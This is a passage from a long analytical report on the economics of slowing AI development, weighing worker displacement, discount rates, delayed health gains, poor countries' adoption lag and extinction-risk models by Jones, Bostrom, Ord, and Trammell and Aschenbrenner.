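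The boom could also end without a pause. Brown calculates that current spending makes sense only if the big AI companies earn $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which he considers very unlikely. Slok says the Nasdaq 100 could fall by as much as half if the spending does not pay off. If a crash is coming anyway, a pause would bring it forward, and only the difference in timing and severity would count as a cost of slowing AI.

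### What workers gain from extra time

In July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers published "We Must Act Now", a statement warning that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and sixteen Nobel laureates were among the first signatories, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that it had almost 2,000 signatures within days, from economists as far apart politically as the left-leaning Paul Krugman and the libertarian Tyler Cowen. The statement calls for urgent preparation for a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Slowing AI would allow more time for that preparation.

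So far AI has displaced few workers. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos que las empresas atribuyeron* (2026) reports that an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries found that 11 percent of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 percent of firms not using it. The clearest effect is on beginners. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations is about 19 percent lower than that of their peers in less exposed ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that this gap, which comes mainly from reduced hiring, has widened.

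People who lose their jobs to AI seem to have a harder time than other laid-off workers. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) describes a study by Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei of more than 15,000 workers laid off from 2016 to 2025. No official survey records whether someone lost a job to AI, so he inferred it from the occupation's exposure, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the post. Since 2025, the workers he classed as displaced by AI have taken about a month longer to find work than the others, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Before 2023, the two groups did not differ significantly. The delay was longer for workers aged 35 and over than for younger ones.

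Speed matters because some workers leave every occupation each year anyway. Suppose technology removes a share L of an occupation's jobs over T years, and a share a of the workforce retires or leaves each year. The share of workers whom employers have to lay off is

layoffs = L − a × T

or zero if the result is negative. With L at 20 percent and a at 3 percent, a two-year transition means that 14 percent of the workforce is laid off. Over three years it is 11 percent, and over seven years or more there are no layoffs. Each extra year spares 3 percent of the workforce. The young pay part of the price, because the occupation shrinks by not hiring them, which resembles the pattern in the employment data.

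Under the formula, stretching a transition out is beneficial. Postponing the same two-year shock by a year spares people only if they use the year, for instance to retrain or choose another career. Governments could raise unemployment benefits or set up wage insurance in that time. School reform would help little, because it takes decades to reach most of the workforce.

Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles gave a formal basis for slowing automation in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, robots replace people in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. People choose their occupation when they are young, and those already in routine jobs can no longer switch. The best policy is to tax robots until the current routine workers have retired, because everyone still working will then have been able to choose an occupation with robots in mind. The tax lowers output,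 but it narrows the wage gap between routine workers and everyone else, and the government cannot compensate routine workers precisely through income taxes alone.

Real workers are less stuck than this assumption implies. Of the long-serving American employees who lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025, 73 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again in January 2026, compared with only 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64. The assumption is therefore closer to the truth for older workers.

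The model supports a tax that slows the use of automation for the rest of current workers' careers, perhaps 25 years for someone who is now 40. A pause on frontier models would slow new capabilities for a year or two but let firms go on adopting today's AI, so it would give workers no respite from it. It might even bring some job cuts forward, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* links deeper integration of AI to falling employment. Only 2 percent of firms have reported AI-related cuts so far, but firms that use AI in more parts of the business are more likely to report them.

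## How should gains decades away be valued, and whose count?

Most of the output lost to a delay would have gone to people living decades from now, who will probably be richer than people today. Over such long periods, the present value of a gain depends heavily on the discount rate. A gain of $1 trillion in 40 years is worth $672 billion today at a rate of 1 percent, $307 billion at 3 percent and $67 billion at 7 percent.

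All three rates are within the range people use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied 7 percent this year to a proposal to loosen a rule on coal-ash wastewater, according to American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation*. Even over 25 years, discounting shrinks the income part of Clancy's trillion-dollar estimate from $765 billion to $533 billion at 3 percent and $357 billion at 7 percent.

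### Impatience and growing wealth

The standard formula splits the discount rate into two parts:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is impatience, the rate at which people mark down future wellbeing simply because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The curvature of utility, γ (gamma), measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, g at 2 percent and γ at 1, the discount rate, ρ + γg, is 3 percent. With γ at 2, it is 5 percent.

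The formula implies that faster growth raises the discount rate, so an estimate of how fast AI will make the economy grow should come before the choice of rate. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled a fully automated economy that grows by 18 percent a year, with ρ at 4 percent and γ at 2. Those values give a discount rate of 40 percent, at which $1 trillion in 40 years is worth less than $2 million today.

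This removes most of the infinite sums that arise when growth exceeds a fixed discount rate. The present value of a permanent gap in output is the first year's loss divided by r − g. Under the formula, r − g equals ρ + (γ − 1)g, which is positive whenever people are impatient and γ is at least 1. With ρ at 1 percent, delaying 4 percent growth by one year costs the United States about $61 trillion if γ is 1 and $12 trillion if γ is 2. For 10 percent growth, the costs are about $240 trillion and $22 trillion.

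Economists and philosophers disagree most about ρ. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, accepts discounting money, since people can invest what they receive early and later recipients need it less. He rejects discounting wellbeing, noting that people in experiments are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit, and he sees strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live. At a ρ of 1 percent, a person's wellbeing a century from now counts 37 percent as much as the same wellbeing today, and at 3 percent it counts 5 percent as much.

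A better reason for a positive ρ is that humanity may not survive to enjoy the gains. Ord prefers to model that risk directly, because present choices can change it and a fixed rate cannot reflect this. That matters for AI because the main argument for slowing down is that it would lower the risk.

### What a tenfold rise in consumption adds

Economists describe the link between consumption and wellbeing with a utility function. The usual one is

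u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ)

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. When γ is 1, the function becomes the natural logarithm, ln c. At either value of γ, a 1 percent raise today adds about 0.01 units for each year it lasts. The table shows what larger rises add.

| Consumption compared with today | Units added if γ = 1 | Units added if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.7 | 0.5 |
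| 10 times | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 0.99 |

With log utility, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2 instead, a tenfold rise adds 0.9 units, 0.5 of them from the first doubling, and no increase can add more than 1.

Delaying a very rich future therefore reduces wellbeing much less than the output figures suggest. Suppose AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent and a one-year delay postpones this. Forty years on, the United States would produce about $130 trillion a year less than without the delay, more than the whole world produces now. But Americans would still be about 50 times as rich as today. If output stands in for consumption, the loss in that year would reduce wellbeing as much as losing $2.4 trillion today if γ is 1, or $47 billion if γ is 2.

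Korinek and Suh chose a value of 2, while Coefficient Giving uses 1 for its grants. The evidence for these values comes from people buying goods that exist now, and Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, doubts that it carries over to very advanced technology. He grants that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. But future people might spend resources on greater mental powers or much longer lives, and he sees no clear reason why additional amounts of those should quickly lose value. The utility function also describes an average person, so it doesn't capture whether most of the gains go to a few people or reach the poor.

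### Health gains lose less of their value

Longer lives need a separate account because people don't tire of them as they do of extra goods. The usual tool is the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, scaled up to one life. In the EPA's example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This does not put a price on any particular person. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central figure as $14.1 million.

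Even regulators disagree about using such figures. The EPA no longer puts a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* calls this decision a break with decades of expert guidance.

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which comes to 62 million a year. If AI will eventually prevent a share s of these deaths, and a slowdown delays that by D years, then

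additional deaths = s × 62 million × D

If AI could prevent 10 percent of annual deaths (s = 10 percent), a one-year delay would result in 6.2 million more deaths. The toll would be 620,000 if s were 1 percent and 31 million if it were 50 percent. The 10 percent figure is purely an assumption. Amodei's forecast that AI will be able to cure most major diseases implies a much higher share.

D will usually be shorter than the pause, partly because new drugs have to go through years of trials however quickly they are designed. If a one-year pause delayed cures by four months, the 6.2 million would fall to about 2 million. Even a small delay in AI could do lasting harm, because faster progress later would not bring back people who died waiting for a cure.

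Preventing a death means postponing it, since someone who survives cancer at 70 will later die of something else, so its value depends on how many years the person gains. About 3 million Americans die each year, so under the 10 percent assumption, a year's delay means 300,000 American deaths that could have been postponed. At $14.1 million each, the loss is $4.2 trillion. If the average patient would have gained ten years, the lost years are worth $0.8 trillion at the US health department's lowest figure ($282,000 a year) and $4.5 trillion at its highest ($1.5 million). For comparison, a one-year delay to a 10 percent gain in output costs $3.1 trillion.

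Health matters more as people get richer. Bostrom cites a 2007 argument by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones that extra consumption quickly loses value while extra years of life do not, so richer societies spend a growing share of their income on health. The size of this effect depends on the utility function. Suppose a year of life is worth about three years' income today, which is close to the lowest US figure. Once consumption has risen tenfold, a year of life is worth about five years' income with log utility, and about 40 years' income if γ is 2. Someone who takes γ to be 2 should therefore care much more about when people stop dying of cancer than about when they become ten times richer.

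### What a delay costs in poor countries

An extra dollar is worth about 21 times as much to a person earning $4,200 a year as to one earning $90,000 if γ is 1, or about 460 times as much if γ is 2. So it matters a great deal whether a slowdown postpones gains in rich countries or poor ones.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) argues that poor countries will adopt productive AI years after rich ones and fall further behind in the meantime. It compares them to a cyclist who starts down a hill 30 seconds behind another and stays 30 seconds behind, while the distance between them grows because both are speeding up. Adoption is slower in poor countries because they have less office work for AI to automate, their firms pay more to borrow, and many lack reliable electricity. Low wages also make machines less attractive. A robot costing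 $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but not if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, Malawi.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) sets out the model behind the argument. In rich countries and China, machines take over tasks slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and do all of them after 15 years. Over those years growth rises from 2 percent to 18 percent, the rate in Korinek and Suh's automated economy. The other low- and middle-income countries, with 5.4 billion people and an average income of $4,200, get the same increase in growth ten years later.

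The ten-year lag is based partly on history. Poor countries got the internet about 6 years after rich ones and mobile phones about 8 years after, and they used each new technology less intensively once they had it. Latham-Proença adds a few years for this slower uptake. As a cross-check, if machines halve in cost every three years and are ten times less competitive with local workers in poor countries, closing the gap takes 3.3 halvings, or about ten years.

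After 25 years, average income in poor countries is a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. This follows from the same formula as a delay at the frontier: 16 extra points of growth for ten years gives e^1.6, or a factor of 4.95. Latham-Proença puts the lost income at $1.25 quadrillion in present value. He also expresses the lost wellbeing as 6.14 quadrillion "Coefficient Giving dollars", or CG$, in which a 1 percent raise for one person for one year is worth CG$500 whatever the person earns. The total depends heavily on the assumptions:

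| Assumption changed (central value) | Lower estimate, in CG$ | Higher estimate, in CG$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lag (10 years) | 3.7 quadrillion at 5 years | 7.6 quadrillion at 20 years |
| Share of remaining tasks that machines take over (100 percent) | 2.3 quadrillion at 50 percent | none |
| Growth under full automation (18 percent) | 3.2 quadrillion at 10 percent | 10.4 quadrillion at 30 percent |
| Length of the transition in rich countries (15 years) | 2.4 quadrillion at 30 years | 9.0 quadrillion at 5 years |

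The $1.25 quadrillion figure overstates what people lose. Latham-Proença discounts it by 4 percent a year, although incomes in the model end up growing by more than 18 percent a year. His wellbeing estimate assumes log utility and no impatience, which together imply that the discount rate should equal the growth rate. Converting the wellbeing estimate back into dollars for someone who earns $4,200 gives about $0.5 quadrillion.

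The blog post also converts the wellbeing gap into 1.86 billion lives by dividing it by CG$3.3 million, the value Coefficient Giving places on a life, which is 66 times its reference income of $50,000. The model does not predict that 1.86 billion people will die. The US health department values a life at $14.1 million, about 157 times average American income, and using that ratio would reduce the figure to about 0.8 billion lives.

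These totals concern a lag behind the frontier, not a slowdown of AI itself, but the model can also be used to estimate the cost of a slowdown. If the frontier is delayed by a year and the lag stays at ten years, poor countries get their boost after eleven years instead of ten. Latham-Proença calculates that shortening the lag from ten years to nine is worth CG$381 trillion, and lengthening it to eleven should cost slightly less. That is roughly $5,900 for each person now living in these countries, or 17 months' income, if AI brings full automation.

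Poor countries bear most of this loss when it is measured in wellbeing rather than dollars. They produce about a fifth of the world's output, so if everyone loses the same percentage of income, they account for a fifth of the lost dollars. They have two thirds of the world's people, so with log utility they account for two thirds of the lost wellbeing. If γ is 2, they account for more than nine tenths.

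The lag may not stay at ten years. Slower progress at the frontier would give poor countries more time to build power stations and train managers, which could shorten it. Coefficient Giving also considers whether AI could shorten the lag directly, for instance by doing the work of scarce chemical engineers, but doubts that this would outweigh the other obstacles. Rasmus Andersen, a reviewer of the post, objected instead that many countries never fully adopted electricity or computers, so "lag" may be too optimistic a description. The model also leaves out trade, migration and foreign investment.

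The assumption about robots matters most. The post concedes that if AI automates only cognitive work, poor countries could specialise in physical goods, and the argument becomes much less important. It also argues that shortening the lag before AI reaches poor countries could bring most of the benefit without speeding up AI. For those countries, cutting the lag by a year is worth as much as bringing the frontier forward by a year, and it doesn't add to the risks of the most advanced systems.

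### People alive now, or everyone who might live

All these estimates stop within a few decades. Counting every future person equally gives a completely different result. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could hold 10^23 people at a time, assuming 10^13 stars with 10 billion people around each. Each second of delay in settling those stars would therefore lose more than 10 trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if computers could simulate human minds.

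Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of potential future wellbeing, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The argument depends more on a long future than on a populous one. Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and that humans have existed for 300,000 years. Even if humanity has 700,000 years left and never leaves Earth, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by one in 700,000. The next table shows how this threshold changes with other assumptions. For people alive now, the table counts only years of life and assumes they have an average of 40 years left, as Bostrom does.

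| Who counts, and what the future holds | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone, for a billion years | 1 in 1 billion |
| Everyone, for 700,000 years | 1 in 700,000 |
| Everyone, with a 10 percent chance of extinction every century | 1 in 1,000 |
| Everyone, but future wellbeing loses 1 percent of its weight each year | 1 in 100 |
| People alive now, if AI would postpone a tenth of deaths by ten years | 1 in 5,000 |
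| People alive now, if AI would end ageing and disease | 1 in 130 |

The third row contains the strongest objection to Bostrom's argument. Removing one danger is worth 10 million years of delay only if humanity then survives for a billion years. If other dangers keep arising, the future is short on average, so removing one danger protects less. Defenders reply that the present danger may be unusual and that a civilisation that gets through it could be safe for a very long time, though there is little evidence either way.

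A threshold of one in a billion also doesn't settle whether to pause. No one can measure so small a change in the risk of extinction, and a pause that lets a less careful developer take the lead might raise the risk. On this view, the economic cost of a delay hardly matters, because almost any delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk and disastrous if it raises it. The dispute is therefore entirely about which of these a delay would do.

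People who reject equal weight for all possible people usually hold a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create future people harms nobody. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone with this view should care much more about speed, because people alive now will only benefit from technologies that arrive before they die. In the last row of the table, AI ends ageing and disease, so everyone who dies during a one-year delay loses as much as they would through extinction. About 1 person in 130 dies each year, so the delay is only justified if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and finds that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

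### When moving everything forward has lasting value

Bostrom's cost of delay assumes that the stars burn out on schedule whether or not people arrive in time. Ord's 2024 essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, drops that assumption, so that moving all progress forward can also bring humanity's end forward. His chapter on longterm trajectories gives the size of the effect in each case. If v_now is the value of a year at today's quality of life, v_end is the value of humanity's final year and all progress moves forward by a short time t, then

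- if the end date is fixed, the gain is about (v_end − v_now) × t
- if the end also comes earlier by t, the gain is about −v_now × t

A delay reverses the signs in both formulas. Neither contains the length of the future, so reaching a given point a year earlier is worth the same whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion, as long as the final year is equally good. But the value of avoiding extinction rises with every year humanity would otherwise survive, so in a long future the risk of extinction outweighs delay.

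Nobody knows which formula applies, but the two combine easily. If p is the probability that the end date is fixed, moving progress forward has a positive expected value when

p > v_now ÷ v_end

Ord calls the possibility of a fixed end date a promising way to rescue the case for progress. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, a 10 percent chance of a fixed end date is enough.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* develops that reply. It argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably less wise, less widespread and shorter-lived than one that lasts until the stars go out, so most of the value lies in futures with a fixed end, and people should act as if they were in one. Part of this argument fails on Ord's own formula, under which an advance is worth more if the final year is better, but not if the civilisation lasts longer. The argument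 still has some force, because a civilisation spread across many worlds would gain far more from one more year. The essay notes that the conclusion reverses if, say, self-inflicted endings are 15 times as likely and fixed endings only 10 times as valuable.

The first objection in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a forum thread, is that Ord assumes a discount rate of zero for wellbeing. With a high enough rate, getting good things earlier is an advantage even if there are fewer of them in total. Ord replies that this defends progress only on the grounds that people don't care much about those who live at the end, which few advocates of progress would want to say.

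Progress might also change the danger itself. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, cited in the same thread, argue that faster growth shortens the time people spend at each dangerous stage of technology and makes them rich enough to pay more for safety. Ord allows that a jump forward can be good if it skips a year's worth of danger, even when the rest of the danger comes sooner. Moving progress forward would also be good if the present year has negative value, because the world would skip a bad year. Someone who gives heavy weight to the suffering of animals in factory farms might think the present year does have negative value.

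Slowing only AI would be what Ord calls differential progress, or changing the speed of some kinds of progress relative to others. He suggests that it may be right to speed up moral and institutional progress while delaying some technologies. But it is hard to know in advance which technologies to delay. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* gives the example of early nuclear physicists, who could have guessed that their work might lead to large explosives but learned only later that it would produce bombs able to destroy whole cities.

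## How much risk of catastrophe is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates how much income people should give up to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. In its model, a planner chooses how long to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of human extinction if it has not happened yet, is 1 percent. When the planner switches the AI off, the growth and the danger both end, and survivors keep the living standard they have reached. Jones calls his hazard rates "completely made up" and focuses on how the answer changes with the assumptions.

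### When to switch the AI off

If g is the growth rate, δ the hazard rate and T the number of years the AI runs, then

consumption = e^(gT) times today's level, and chance of survival = e^(−δT)

One more year of AI raises consumption by g in every future year. It also adds a chance δ of losing all those years. To compare the two, let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For each future year, the gain is then g years of consumption and the expected loss is δ × v. The planner should run the AI until

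v = g ÷ δ

Population and impatience drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

US regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. The ratio g ÷ δ is 10, so the AI should run until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. How long that takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility.

With log utility (γ = 1), v equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, or when consumption is 55 times today's. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction is 33 percent.

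With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. The next table adds results for γ = 3, which Jones also reports, and for γ = 1.5, which follow from the same formula.

| Curvature (γ) | Years the AI runs | Consumption compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33 percent |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 times | 8 percent |
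| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2 percent |

Most of the drop happens between 1 and 1.5, so log utility is the outlier. Even with log utility, the gamble is less attractive than a 55-fold rise in income suggests. It offers a 67 percent chance of 10 units of wellbeing a year, or 6.7 on average, compared with 6 for certain today. The planner would value a risk-free doubling of income just as much.

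The result is also very sensitive to the hazard rate. At 2 percent a year, g ÷ δ is 5, below today's v of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature.

Poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk, because a year of their life is worth fewer years of their consumption. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption (v = 2.5) to someone who consumes half the American average. At a hazard rate of 2 percent, this person would want to run the AI until their consumption reached 86 percent of today's American average, while the average American would refuse to start. But the formula fails for the very poor, because it implies that life is worse than death below a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less and plainly want to go on living, so a single curve fitted to Americans can't settle how much risk the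 whole world should accept.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, people who refuse the AI still get ordinary growth. Their consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and 1 percent of them die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With the AI, either growth rises to 10 percent a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. The AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200. Adopting it carries a one-time risk of extinction, and the table shows the largest risk that the planner would accept.

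| Curvature (γ) | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 27 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

Infinite consumption adds so little at γ = 2 because it can raise utility only from 6 to a ceiling of 7. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result "unappealing".

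Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction far more than extra consumption does. In the model, each year counts 2 percent less than the one before, half because of discounting and half because of deaths. An endless stream of years therefore counts as 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 full years. If the death rate halves, the total rises to 1 ÷ 0.015, or 67 years. A planner who cared only about years of life would accept up to a 25 percent risk of extinction for that gain (1 − 50/67). Faster growth adds about 4 percentage points to this when γ is 2. Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are "in the same units", so a cut in one can offset a rise in the other.

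When Jones lowers the discount rate until distant generations count almost fully, the acceptable risk for a singularity with longer lives rises to 91 percent, even with γ = 3. This appears compatible with Bostrom's conclusion that anyone who counts future people should put safety before speed, because Jones's planner must adopt AI now or never, so refusing it deprives every future generation of a longer life. A planner who could wait a few years for a safer AI would lose only a few years of those benefits. Jones says that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that his calculation applies only then. His cutoffs can therefore help decide whether to give up AI for good, but they are a poor guide to whether to slow it.

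These cutoffs also depend on how the planner values population. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) assumes that AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, which raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 52 percent. When additional people count for less as the population grows, the figure falls to 36 percent with a logarithmic curve and 8 percent with a steeper one. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, which would lower all these cutoffs.

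### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

In the simple model, switching the AI off ends all growth. Tom Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (effective altruists) instead lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. With γ at 1.01, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner never switches the AI on. Running the AI is less attractive because it now adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and because people who will get richer anyway have more to lose from extinction and less to gain from getting rich sooner.

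Houlden then let the planner wait before starting. In this version, AI brings growth of 30 percent a year, and a six-month pause lowers the hazard rate from 1 percent a year to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause was worthwhile only when curvature was low and either the planner was patient or the pause achieved the larger cut. The best case raised the total value of the future by 3.3 percent, and the losses in other cases were around 0.4 percent.

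He also calculated the best pause length, assuming that the hazard rate falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. His original table showed pauses of 5 and 13 years for two cases with low curvature and no pause for γ of 2 or 3. In August 2025 he added a correction because the code had stopped at local optima, pauses better than slightly longer or shorter ones but not the best overall. With the new code, non-zero pauses are best in cases where the table had none.

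The value of a pause depends heavily on how fast the hazard rate falls during it. With γ = 2 and impatience of 5 percent a year, the best pause is about five and a half years if the hazard rate falls by 20 percent a year. The planner then runs the AI for almost seven years at a total risk of 2.3 percent, compared with three and a half years at 3.5 percent without a pause. If the hazard rate falls by only 10 percent a year, the best pause is about two and a half years and is barely better than not pausing. The example doesn't show whether safety research during a pause could cut the danger that quickly, and Houlden warns against taking any of his figures literally.

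### What a lower risk is worth

In another paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI for granted and asks what people should pay to make it safer. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk. If a life is worth $10 million, each person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death.

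What they should actually spend also depends on how well the money works. Jones's formula is

share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year.

In Jones's central case, the risk is 1 percent over the next ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. If the planner has a γ of 2 and ignores future generations, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The figure ranges from 5.9 percent, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if the planner also values one future generation as large as the present one. In 10 million simulations with randomly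 drawn assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent, but spending nothing was best in a third of them.

These shares are too high by Jones's own accounting. He values removing all the avoidable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The error arises because the equation in the March 2025 draft counts only one year of lost consumption, although people give it up for ten.

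With the units matched, the first dollar spent in the central case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds 2.4 percent. The table shows the corrected results under Jones's other assumptions.

| Risk of extinction without any spending | Best yearly spending, counting only people alive now | Best yearly spending, counting one future generation too |
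|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0 | 2.7 percent of GDP |
| 2 percent | 0 | 10 percent |
| 5 percent | 8.3 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 percent | 15.8 percent | 27 percent |

The correction weakens Jones's claim that even a small risk justifies heavy spending by purely selfish people, but the case remains strong at the levels of risk that many AI researchers consider realistic. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without any appeal to the distant future.

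At the same value of life, $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. If AI would bring a one-off 10 percent gain in output, delaying it by a year costs $3.1 trillion, which is worthwhile if the delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points. If AI would raise growth to 4 percent permanently, a one-year delay costs about $12 trillion with γ = 2 and $61 trillion with γ = 1, so it would have to lower the risk by more than 0.35 and 1.8 percentage points, respectively. Including lost health gains would raise these thresholds, and counting lives outside the United States would change both the cost and the benefit of delay.

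According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, Jones is now on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic but wrote both papers before the move.

### When faster growth lowers the risk

Jones's models assume that the world is perfectly safe without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption. If dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, standing still leaves people exposed to them indefinitely. Even a small yearly risk then makes catastrophe nearly certain eventually, so moving faster can be safer.

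The chance of surviving depends on the sum of all future hazard rates:

chance of survival = e^(−sum of yearly hazard rates)

Humanity can survive forever only if this sum is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero eventually. Faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology, but it may also make each step to a new level more dangerous.

State hazard is the danger that builds up the longer the world stays at a given level of technology, like the threat of nuclear war in a world with nuclear weapons. Step hazard is the danger that comes with each advance to a higher level, like the risk that a new kind of AI escapes control when a company first trains it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call these state risk and transition risk.

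Suppose a safe future is 20 advances away, and each advance takes one year at normal speed. The table shows the total chance of catastrophe along the way.

| Source of danger | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard of 0.5 percent a year | 18 percent | 9.5 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Step hazard of 0.5 percent per advance at any speed | 9.5 percent | 9.5 percent | 9.5 percent |
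| Step hazard of 0.5 percent per advance, doubling when speed doubles | 4.9 percent | 9.5 percent | 18 percent |
| State hazard of 0.1 percent a year, plus a step hazard of 0.4 percent that doubles with speed | 7.7 percent | 9.5 percent | 16 percent |

In the first row, faster progress is safer. In the second, speed makes no difference, which is the implicit assumption in Jones's models. In the third, slower is always safer. In the last row, risk is lowest at half of normal speed. At a quarter of normal speed, the state hazard builds up for so long that the total risk is back at 9.5 percent.

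The benefit of speed in the first row also depends on safety improving along with technology. Suppose instead that protective institutions improve by 3 percent a year however fast technology grows, that danger grows at the same rate as technology, and that the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a year. If technology grows by 2 percent a year, the hazard rate falls by 1 percent a year, and the total chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. If technology grows by 1 percent a year, the chance is 4.9 percent. If it grows by 3 percent or more, the hazard rate never falls and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include a similar example to show how their result can fail.

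### Richer societies buy more safety

Their main answer to this objection is that protection will increase as people get richer, because they should be willing to spend more on safety, just as they spend a growing share of their income on health. In the model, new technology always raises the danger if nobody responds, but a planner chooses how much potential consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning risky technologies or paying for pandemic detection.

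At first the planner does nothing to reduce the risk, because consumption is still so valuable, and the hazard rate rises. Once people are rich enough, the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have used to describe how pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. It would explain why the present might be unusually dangerous, because technology is already powerful enough to destroy civilisation but people are not yet rich enough to pay for adequate protection.

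In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1. With log utility (γ = 1), the planner cuts the hazard rate, but too slowly for the sum of all future hazards to stay finite. Jones's planner takes the most risk at this same value of γ.

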